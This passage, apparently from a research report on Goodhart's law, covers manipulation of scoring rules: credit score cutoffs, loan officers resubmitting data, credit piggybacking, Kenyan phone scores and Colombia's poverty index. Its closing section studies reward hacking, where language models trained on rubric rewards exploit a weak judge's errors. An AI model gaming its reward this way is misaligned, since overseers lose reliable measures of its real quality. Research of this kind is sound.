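If an investigation costs 1% of the loan and exposes half of those who would default, the lender should investigate only at credit scores where more than 2% of applicants would default. Just above the cutoff score, 2% of borrowers default, compared with only about 1% just below it, where the lender investigates and turns away half of those who would default.

To test the two explanations, Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate jumped at a score of 620, but the share of loans lenders sold did not. *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011) reports the same pattern in loans made in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had almost stopped buying mortgages.

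Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two markets, one in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans and one in which private investors did. But 18% of the loans in Bubb and Kaufman's main sample had moved between the two kinds of owner, so the markets were not separate. In the reply's figures for one lender, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12%. Such a small change in sales seems unlikely to have caused such a large change in defaults. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) maintained that securitization did affect lenders' checks on low-documentation subprime loans, partly through how quickly lenders could sell them.

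Bubb and Kaufman seem to have the better explanation of the jump at 620. Their explanation weakens one argument that securitization made lenders careless, but the growing errors that Rajan and colleagues found don't depend on the cutoff. Both sides also accept that lenders screened borrowers less just above 620 and that more of those loans defaulted than loans just below it, so a higher score around the cutoff went with a higher risk of default, although nobody had altered the scores.

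### Loan officers who try again

Bank staff can also change the inputs. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a large European bank that decided on consumer loans entirely by formula. A loan officer typed in the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system rejected any application rated worse than a cutoff, and the officer could not overrule it. But the officer could change the details and ask for a new rating.

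Officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The bank's ordinary records kept only the last attempt. A little-used risk system stored every attempt, but most officers didn't know this.

One application for a €4,000 loan in May 2009, when the cutoff was 11, went like this:

| Time | Existing debts | Monthly income | Rating | Result |
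|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Rejected |
| 4:14 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Rejected |
| 4:15 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passed, but the officer withdrew it |
| 4:15 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Rejected |
| 4:16 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Loan made |

The officer seems to have tried a more accurate debt figure, seen the application fail, and gone back to the figure that passed.

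Between May 2008 and June 2010, officers made 442,255 attempts on 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 each. Even applications that first got the best possible rating averaged about 1.45 attempts, presumably because officers make typing errors and customers change their minds about the loan. But the number of attempts jumped just beyond the cutoff. In 2008, when the cutoff was 14, applications first rated 14 averaged 2.09 attempts and those first rated 15 averaged 3.23. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cutoff to 11 without lowering its sales targets. Average attempts on applications first rated 12, which now failed, rose from 1.93 to 2.76.

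If the officers had only been correcting mistakes, loans that took many attempts should have been no riskier than others with the same final rating. At the cutoff, they were much riskier:

| Final rating | Defaults within a year, one or two attempts | Defaults within a year, three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (the cutoff in 2008) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 11 (the cutoff from 2009) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

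There was no significant difference at the other ratings, where officers gained much less from an extra attempt. The first rating predicted who would repay, but the improvement between the first and last rating did not. Together, these results are strong evidence of gaming.

The officers changed the inputs that were easiest to change. The rating combined an outside credit score, facts such as age, the customer's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. Among applications that failed at first, only the financial score clearly improved. Defaults were higher where officers had reduced the customer's debts or costs. Officers needed a document such as a salary certificate to add income, but they could leave out a debt without any paperwork. They also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers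 couldn't edit.

This is the closest human case so far to reinforcement learning, because the officers submitted an input, saw its score at once, and kept what scored well. They made about three attempts on a typical application just beyond the cutoff, far fewer than the answers an AI model tries in training, and they faced random checks of their paperwork after the loan was made. Even so, about 16% of the applications that failed on the first attempt passed on the last.

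The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analyses a company experiment in which moving loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay increased lending by 31% and the default rate by 28%. This supports the view that the bonus, not just careless staff, caused the problem.

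The first rating was the informative one, partly because officers thought nobody would see it. If the bank had based its decision on that rating alone, officers would have had a reason to enter better figures from the start. Making the bonus depend on repayment would address the motive directly.

### Renting a stranger's credit history

Few borrowers can edit their own credit records, but from 2007 companies began selling a way to add someone else's good credit history to them. An American with a credit card can name other people as *authorized users*, who may use the card but don't have to pay the bill. Parents often do this for their children. The account's history then appears on the authorized user's credit record, including the years before they were added. In *piggybacking*, a person with a poor record pays a company to add them to a stranger's old account in good standing. The company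 gives the stranger part of the fee, and the customer never receives the card or its number.

This is a pure case of causal Goodhart. People with long, clean credit histories tend to repay, but adding such a history to someone's file doesn't make them more likely to repay.

To estimate how much a borrower could gain, Avery and colleagues added one excellent account to each of 232,467 real credit records from 2003 and calculated the change in the Federal Reserve's imitation score. The added account dated from 1987 and had a $15,000 limit and no missed payments. The average score rose by 6.9 points on the 100-point scale. For people with at most two accounts of their own, the average rose from 44.6 to 64.0. Over a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up at least one risk category.

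The gain was much smaller for people who had recently missed payments. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more late payments in the past two years moved up to the next category. A rented account can add history to an empty record, but it does much less to offset missed payments. These figures show how much an unusually good account could help. Nobody seems to have measured how many people bought one.

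The obvious fix was to ignore authorized users' accounts. Avery and colleagues rebuilt their formulas without these accounts to test how much worse they would rank borrowers. They calculated the shares of bad and good borrowers who scored below each point, and used the largest gap between the two shares as their measure. The gap fell only from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points. The loss was larger for people with few accounts or short histories. Authorized users' accounts were the easiest to abuse, and they were most informative about these people, who stood to gain most from abusing them.

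Fair Isaac announced in 2007 that its next version, FICO 08, would leave out authorized-user accounts. It reversed the decision the following year, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* (2008), after lenders pointed to a law against discrimination in lending. The law requires lenders to consider accounts that a husband and wife share, partly because credit bureaus had often listed joint accounts only under the husband's name. Credit records generally don't show whether an authorized user is the account holder's spouse, so a formula can't simply exclude users who aren't spouses.

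FICO instead added a filter to detect abuse. In *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts*, it promised that the filter would materially reduce the effect of tampering while still counting the accounts of real family members, but it kept the method secret. Secrecy makes the filter harder for piggybacking companies to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the filter works.

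Piggybacking companies may have exaggerated too. When the US Federal Trade Commission sued a firm that promised to lift customers' scores into the 700s, a Fair Isaac scientist testified for the government. Duque-Ribeiro, in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*, reports that Fair Isaac's simulations rarely showed a low score rising that far quickly. This fits Avery and colleagues' finding that a good account does little for people with recent missed payments.

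### Score inflation in the pandemic

Credit scores also rose during the pandemic, when few people were trying to game them. Americans received government payments, spent less and paid off debts, and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. The government suspended repayments for about 40 million people with federal student loans. According to FICO, the average score rose from 706 in April 2019 to a peak of 718, and was still 715 in April 2025.

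Some of this improvement was temporary. Auto Remarketing's trade report *TransUnion study* describes research by the credit bureau TransUnion on people who had recently moved into a higher score band. Some groups of these people fell behind on payments as often as people with lower scores had in the past. This is regressional Goodhart without any gaming, because a lender who picked people with newly high scores was partly picking those whom the relief had helped most.

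The risk at a given score changed as a result. The Federal Reserve (2024) reports that the share of subprime car loans (scores below 620 in both years) with late payments rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. Inflated scores can't be the only cause, because prices and interest rates also rose in those years.

Student loans were a large gap in the data because missed student loan payments did not appear in credit records until February 2025. In the next three months, lenders added a missed payment to the records of 6.1 million people, according to FICO figures in a KEYT news report (2025). Many of these people must have been struggling before their scores reflected it. The share of Americans with subprime scores rose from 18.5% in June 2024 to 20.0% in September 2025, according to Federal Reserve data (2025). FICO later reported an average score of 714 and attributed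 the decline mainly to the return of student loan payments and reporting.

It's less clear whether borrowers with a given score are still riskier than they were before the pandemic. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve found that recent car loans were still going bad more often than pre-pandemic ones, but it also pointed to high car prices, which mean larger loans. Lenders have become more careful with credit cards. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* found that people who opened accounts in 2021 and 2022 had lower scores than those who opened them shortly before the pandemic, but by the end of 2024 new cardholders' average score was above its earlier level. None of these 2025 figures compares borrowers with the same score, so they can't show whether someone with a 680 today is a worse risk than someone with a 680 in 2019.

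### Why credit scores still rank borrowers

FICO responds to complaints about drift by saying that its score is only meant to rank borrowers. In *‘FICO Drift’: What Is It, and What Causes It?*, the company accepts that the chance of repayment at a given score changes over time, but maintains that people with higher scores are still more likely to repay. FICO has an interest in this view because it sells the score. Its competitor VantageScore, in *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”*, likewise treats changing risk within a score band as normal and urges lenders to adjust their cutoffs, which allows them to keep using the same score.

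Some independent evidence supports the ranking. Avery and colleagues measured a large gap, 57 points, between good and bad borrowers in records from 2003 and 2004, when lenders had been using FICO scores for over a decade. But they fitted and tested their formulas on the same people, which inflates the gap. The result also shows only that credit records were still informative, not that an old formula would have kept working. At the European bank, loans at the cutoff rating defaulted at least three times as often as the bank's average loan, so the rating still separated riskier customers from safer ones even with officers gaming the system.

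Credit scores are probably this durable mainly because a credit history is hard to fake. Lenders, not borrowers, report the payments, and a good history takes years to build. Fair Isaac says that even deliberate efforts to improve a score usually take three to six months. Most of those efforts consist of paying on time and reducing debt, which also make a borrower less likely to default. Piggybacking was attractive because it gave borrowers years of credit history without having to wait years to build it.

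Scorers also find out fairly quickly when they are wrong. The credit bureaus' records can supply both the inputs to a score and the outcome, whether people repaid, so a new formula can be tested on millions of people within a year or two. However, this test reveals little about people whom lenders turned down. CMS has had no comparable record of costs in Medicare Advantage.

Finally, companies keep refitting their formulas and can change how they treat an input that people abuse, as Fair Isaac did with authorized users. Refitting works best when the abuse is rare or the formula can do without the input. It would not have helped much at the European bank, where officers could have found the new cutoff in a few attempts. Refitting would be even harder for phone-based credit scores like those in Kenya, because people can change how they use their phones within a day.

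## Publishing the rule: evidence from Kenya and Colombia

FICO keeps its formula secret, while CMS and the American transplant network publish theirs. When a rule is published, people can check and contest its decisions, but they can also see which inputs to change. An experiment in Kenya measured how much accuracy a rule loses when people can read it. In Colombia, the government explained the formula for a poverty score to the local officials who collected the data, and suspicious scores soon became common.

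### A model of gaming

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, start with a rule that pays each person

payment = α + βx

Here x is some behaviour, such as the number of calls a person makes in a week, β is its weight and α is a constant. Each person has a natural value of x, which they would choose if nobody were scoring it. Moving x by d costs them ½cd², where c is their manipulation cost, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

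A person who changes x by d gains βd at a cost of ½cd². The net gain is largest when β − cd = 0, or d = β/c, so the rule is applied to x + β/c instead of x. With several inputs, β becomes a vector of weights and the costs form a matrix C, and behaviour moves from x to x + C⁻¹β. The matrix also allows for side effects. For example, a person who is paid for missed calls might send more texts, asking friends to ring.

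A standard rule is fitted to natural behaviour. A *strategy-robust* rule is fitted to the behaviour that the rule itself will cause, so its α and β minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where y is the payment the person should get.

Suppose y equals the natural x, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The standard rule has a weight of 1 and a constant of 0, and makes no errors on natural behaviour. If everyone has a manipulation cost of 1, they all raise x by 1 and every payment is 1 too high. Lowering the constant to −1 makes the rule perfectly accurate again, but each person has spent 0.5 on gaming and gained nothing.

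Now suppose half the people have a cost of 1 and the other half can't move x at all. The first group's payments rise by β², and nobody can tell who belongs to it. The best constant is −β²/2, which leaves an average squared error of

(1 − β)² + β⁴/4

The first term comes from giving the natural x too little weight, and the second from not knowing who gamed. With a weight of 1, the error is 0.25. The best weight is about 0.77, the solution to β³ + 2β = 2, and it reduces the error to about 0.14.

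| Who can move the input | Weight | Constant | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, standard rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone, constant corrected | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Half, standard rule | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half, constant corrected | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half, weight also corrected | 0.77 | −0.30 | 0.14 |

So equal gaming only inflates scores, but unequal gaming destroys information. Medicare's uniform cut to private plans' scores can correct only the first problem.

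The economists Frankel and Kartik studied this loss in *Muddled Information* (2019) and *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020). They argue that a decision-maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than seems justified. The commitment matters because the decision-maker will always be tempted to break it. In the example above, once people have responded to a weight of 0.77, a new regression on their behaviour would give a weight of 0.87. A decision-maker who kept refitting would end up at about 0.85, with an error of 0.15. The refitted weight is the best one for the data already collected, but it doesn't account for the extra gaming that a higher weight will cause.

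Gaming can even improve a rule if it is easiest for the people the rule is meant to identify. A test of computer skills that a skilled person could hack might be an example. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations of this kind, the standard rule's error fell from 24.6 to 20.5 when people gamed it. When gaming was instead hardest for the people the rule was meant to identify, the error rose to 80.1.

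### Cutoffs

Many rules give a yes or a no instead of a payment that rises smoothly. Computer scientists call the problem of designing such rules *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. They treat it as a game in which the decision-maker publishes a rule and applicants then change their inputs if the benefit is worth the effort or expense.

With a cutoff, only people close to it have a reason to change anything. Suppose a lender wants borrowers with a natural score of at least 620, and anyone can easily add up to 20 points. People with natural scores from 600 to 619 will then get loans. The lender can correct this by raising the cutoff to 640, but borrowers between 620 and 639 must then game the score to get a loan they deserve. If only some of them know how, the lender turns the others away, so unequal ability to game the score causes errors here too.

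Hardt and colleagues showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They also gave a fast method for some kinds of manipulation cost, including the kind in the model above.

### Why a shorter formula doesn't help

A short formula might seem safer because it has fewer inputs to game. A common way to get one is *LASSO*, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights, λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …), to the prediction error. As λ rises, the weights shrink and the least useful inputs drop out.

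"Useful" here means useful for predicting natural behaviour. In a simulation with two inputs, the first had a true weight of 1.4 and a manipulation cost of 4, while the second had a true weight of 1 and a manipulation cost of 32. LASSO dropped the second input first and kept the first, which was eight times easier to manipulate. The robust rule moved weight towards the second input as manipulation became easier. Similarly, fitting LASSO to heart patients' records from before 2018 could not have shown that balloon pumps would become an easy way to gain priority.

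Refitting the rule after people have gamed it can also fail. In another simulation, Björkegren and colleagues made manipulation ten times as hard for half the people as for the other half. A standard regression on three inputs had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 once people responded to it. Refitting cut the weight on the input that was easiest to manipulate and reduced the error to 1,491. But that input then looked reliable again, so the next refit restored its weight and the error went back above 4,200. The rule had still not settled after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule's error was 6.9.

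These costs were chosen to show how much damage gaming can do, so the size of the errors isn't a guide to real cases. The swings also depend on refitting with only the latest data. In the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the error settles at 7.2 when each refit uses all the data collected so far.

### The Kenyan experiment

In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a phone-based lender. These lenders compute credit scores from how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned to influence their scores. Bloomberg reported that one man used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day.

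Björkegren and colleagues built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of texts sent in the evening. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. The payments were similar in size to a typical phone loan, about $5.

In some weeks, participants were paid the same however they used their phones, which showed their natural behaviour. In others the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Comparing the two gave the manipulation costs. The last column of this table divides 1 cent by each cost, as the model does:

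| Behaviour | Manipulation cost | Extra actions a week if paid 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received from 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, which cost more. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, because someone else has to make them. Complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

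People also differed in how easily they could game the rule, and in the model, gaming is harmful because of these differences. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming only 9% easier than the others did. But when differences that the survey didn't explain are included, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

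Intuition was a poor guide to how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. Their predictions implied that making a call was about 1.4 times as hard to manipulate as sending a text, but in the experiment it was about 14 times as hard. Across behaviours, predicted and measured difficulty had a correlation of 0.30.

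In the final weeks the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) "if the app guesses" that the owner was, for example, a high earner. Other versions rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or good with technology. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard rule, fitted with LASSO, or a robust one, and randomly decided whether to publish it. All participants knew which trait the app was meant to guess. Those with a published rule also got the weights in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn.

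No rule had more than three inputs, so that people could read it on a small screen. These were the two rules for income, in cents:

- standard: 301 + 0.625 × calls made − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received
- robust: 305 + 0.542 × calls made − 0.107 × texts sent − 0.121 × evening texts

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters. It didn't drop texts entirely, because an input that people can manipulate may still carry some information.

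### What publishing cost

The payment each person should have received depended on the characteristic itself, such as their income in the first survey. This table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule in use, secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
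| Rule in use, published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The published robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's and about 11% higher than its own when secret. The 23% and 9.3% estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, respectively. An earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), reported them as 17% and 6%.

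The $0.51 difference between the two published rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The robust rule also did better for income alone, but with at most 90 weekly observations per published rule, that difference could easily be due to chance.

When people could see the scoring rules, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rules rewarded, although few were statistically significant on their own. When the rules were secret, only 39% did. For example, people trying to look like high earners without seeing the rule seem to have sent more texts, which lowered their pay.

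The experiment is good evidence that robust rules hold up better when published, but the 23% may not apply to other scores. Björkegren and colleagues chose characteristics partly because the two methods gave clearly different rules for them, a criterion they added after registering their plan. They acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming.

The scores were also weak from the start. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The intelligence rule was meant to pay $10 to people who scored above the median on a test and nothing to the rest. The standard rule's predicted error without gaming was $4.97, barely better than the error of about $5.00 from paying everyone $5. The experiment therefore shows how much noise gaming can add to a weak score, but it is less informative about what would happen to a strong one such as MELD.

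One check on the results leaves out people who had earlier been paid for a behaviour that appeared in their rule, since they might have learned from the practice. Among the rest, the robust rule still did better than the standard one, but both rules unexpectedly had larger errors when secret than when published (for the standard rule, $5.12 against $4.68). The $5.12 figure is very imprecise and probably depends heavily on a few rules with few people left in the sample. Even so, the evidence that robust rules do better looks firmer than the estimate of how much publishing increases errors.

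The model predicted that publishing robust rules would cause a loss of $0.36, close to the actual $0.35. But it predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rules, far above the actual $4.64. The method seems to work by avoiding rules that people could game badly, so the costs it uses may not need to be precise. In simulations, even the costs implied by the survey captured most of the benefit for income, though they made no real difference for intelligence.

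A simpler remedy is to ban the inputs that are easiest to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues simulated LASSO rules that could use only the half of behaviours that were hardest to manipulate. For income, the predicted error of the published rule fell from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the robust rule's $3.59. For intelligence, the ban removed useful inputs and slightly increased the error. A ban may therefore be good enough in some cases, but someone still has to measure which inputs are easy to manipulate.

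### Colombia's poverty index

In the early 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who should get state aid. The score, called SISBEN, combined answers to about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education, income and the members of the household. For most programmes, a family in a town or city qualified with a score of 47 or less. The main benefit was subsidised health insurance.

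The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but each municipality ran the interviews and entered the answers. Mayors and their parties stood to gain votes if more people qualified, so the officials who controlled the data had a reason to keep scores low.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the urban records for 1994 to 2003, covering about 18 million people. At first, many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. The version published in 2011 calls the timing of interviews strategic and the later changes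 to scores corrupt.

Most officials seem to have changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers, they usually got the recorded score. But about 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families in the same town and month. Of these people, 91% were interviewed after 1997, and 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31.

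Less careful officials in four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce. In 720 municipalities, the income part of some scores didn't match the answers, probably because someone entered the wrong minimum wage. The formula measured income in multiples of the minimum wage, so entering too high a figure made everyone look poorer. Camacho and Conover can't tell how often this was deliberate.

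Colombia's 1999 recession could have lowered scores, but it would not have produced a jump at exactly 47. Household surveys from 1997 and 2003, where nobody had a reason to cheat, show no jump when scored with the same formula. The number of interviews in poor and less poor neighbourhoods also stayed fairly steady, so officials had not simply become better at finding poor families.

The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers. These patterns suggest that politicians were responsible for much of the cheating and that the risk of exposure restrained them, though the evidence on exposure is weaker.

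Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. This is a rough calculation, and some of those people may have been poor enough to deserve help.

It's hard to say how much of this the pamphlet caused. Around the same time, residents were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, so officials had more reason to cheat anyway. The pamphlet made cheating easier because officials could work out which answers would bring a family below 47. They also had less to do than the participants who learned the rule in Nairobi, since they only had to type a different answer and didn't have to change how they used their phones.

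Households can game such scores too. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that families in the country of Georgia bunched at a welfare score's cutoff, and attribute the bunching to the families themselves. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early draft of the Kenyan study, cites research from Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census lowered reported ownership in a later survey by 16%.

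### Repairs in Colombia

Colombia introduced a second version of the index in 2003. According to *Notas de Política*, a policy series from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, the new version had new inputs and a secret formula. It left out income, which was easy to misreport. The most important input became the official rating of the family's housing on the scale Colombia uses to classify neighbourhoods. The government also set rules for interviews during election campaigns and did more to verify the data.

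The second version resisted manipulation better, but after almost seven years there were signs that people had begun to manipulate the housing rating as well. The third version, due in 2010, replaced that rating with other indicators. Since several things changed at once, nobody can say how much the secrecy contributed to the improvement. *Notas de Política* puts more emphasis on revising the index regularly, before people learn to get around it.

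The digital rights group Karisma reports that under the fourth version, the government now compares people's answers with 34 public and private databases. This makes manipulation harder whether or not people know the formula, much as German inspectors made false reports of dialysis riskier without changing MELD.

### When secrecy makes things worse

Secrecy works best if nobody can guess the rule. It may also discourage gaming when people are unsure of the rule and dislike risk, since their effort might be wasted. But secret rules leak, usually to only some people.

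In the example where everyone has a manipulation cost of 1, publishing the rule doesn't reduce accuracy, because everyone games equally and the constant offsets the change. If the rule is secret and half the people learn it from a friend or a consultant, only they will game it. The error is then at least 0.14, the same as when half the people can't game at all. Publishing the rule to the other half would bring the error back to zero, although everyone would then spend effort on gaming.

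A secret rule can also fail because it corrects for gaming that never happens. The constant of −1 in that example corrects for everyone raising x by 1. If people don't know the rule and don't raise x, every payment is 1 too low and the squared error is 1. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) studies this problem for yes-or-no decisions, where applicants have to guess a hidden rule from other people's results. It calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity" and gives conditions under which this is positive, meaning that the decision-maker would do better to publish the rule.

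These results depend on people knowing how to respond once they see the rule, and on the decision-maker predicting their responses well. In Kenya, secrecy reduced errors overall, at least for people who saw a rule for only a week. Secrecy would probably protect a lender less over several years, as the man with 30 SIM cards showed.

Secrecy protects a scoring rule even less when every attempt gets a score, as happened with the European bank's loan officers. A language model in training gets far more scored attempts than those officers did, so it can learn to exploit a checklist it has never been shown.

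## Checklists as rewards: judge errors and missing criteria

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. No program can check whether medical advice is sound, so in 2025 researchers began using rubrics to train models on tasks like this. A language model usually writes a separate checklist for each question, and a judge decides which items an answer meets. The policy can exploit the judge's mistakes, and even if the judge makes none, it can neglect anything the checklist leaves out.

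### How rubric rewards work

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained small models on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, using this reward:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each criterion has a weight w and a score c, which is 1 if the judge decides that answer y to question x meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

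One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. These are the criteria in shortened form, with the weights for each category:

| The answer should | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
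| Use the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommend about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explain why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Show the calculation, then note the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Use the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Say that the results call for cautious treatment | Optional | 0.3 |
| Not give the full amount without a warning | Pitfall | 0.9 |

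The weights add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer calculates 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. It deserves credit only for the formula and the patient's data, so its reward should be 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. The fourth item requires both the calculation and the lower dose, but a judge that sees the calculation and overlooks the missing lower dose will award the 0.7 points anyway, which raises the reward to 0.45.

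Anyone can check the list and the arithmetic, but a large language model assigns each 0 or 1, and that step is not transparent. CURB65 uses inputs such as a blood test and a breathing rate, whereas a rubric's inputs are closer to a doctor's opinion that a patient's abdomen contains "moderate" fluid.

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with checklists written by doctors. Rubric training improved scores on it by up to 31% compared with training on a judge's rating from 1 to 10. In the version that did best, the judge read the checklist but gave one overall mark instead of adding up points. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the test, so answers it scored too highly in training could be scored too highly again. The judge's errors can't explain a gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

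In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user requests. They used small programs alongside the judge for questions that a program could settle, such as whether a text contains a certain word. They saw a sign of gaming in early experiments, when the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a question to every checklist, asking whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context. The original checklists had left this out, perhaps because it seemed too obvious.

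### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy exploits its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question on each of five passes through the data, so the judge graded about 80 answers per question.

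The runs in each subject differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same checklists. The panel's verdicts never affected training, so its score was a held-out measure.

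Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 3, the rate is 30%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as an error, so the rate is a conservative estimate.

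| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge: agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 76% |
| Weak judge: exploitation rate | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge: agreement with the panel before training | 92% | 92% |
| Strong judge: exploitation rate | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge was right about most medical criteria before training, yet by the end nearly two-thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reliably predict how it will perform in training, because training favours any answer that scores well, including one scored well by mistake. With larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, instead of 7 billion, the medical exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

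A rising rate could mean that the policy was finding more of the judge's mistakes, or that real improvements had run out, leaving mostly errors among the new credits. Either way, the panel's scores show that training had stopped helping. In medicine they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising until about the end.

HealthBench scores, which came from different checklists and a different judge, followed the same pattern:

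| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain to exploitation after step 200, but it still finished well above its starting point.

The panel can be wrong too, so the HealthBench comparison with medical experts matters. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the models' verdicts on a separate set of answers, with 100 meaning perfect agreement with the experts. Panel members scored about 80, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76. By this standard the two judges were fairly close, and some of the "errors" may just be disagreements between models.

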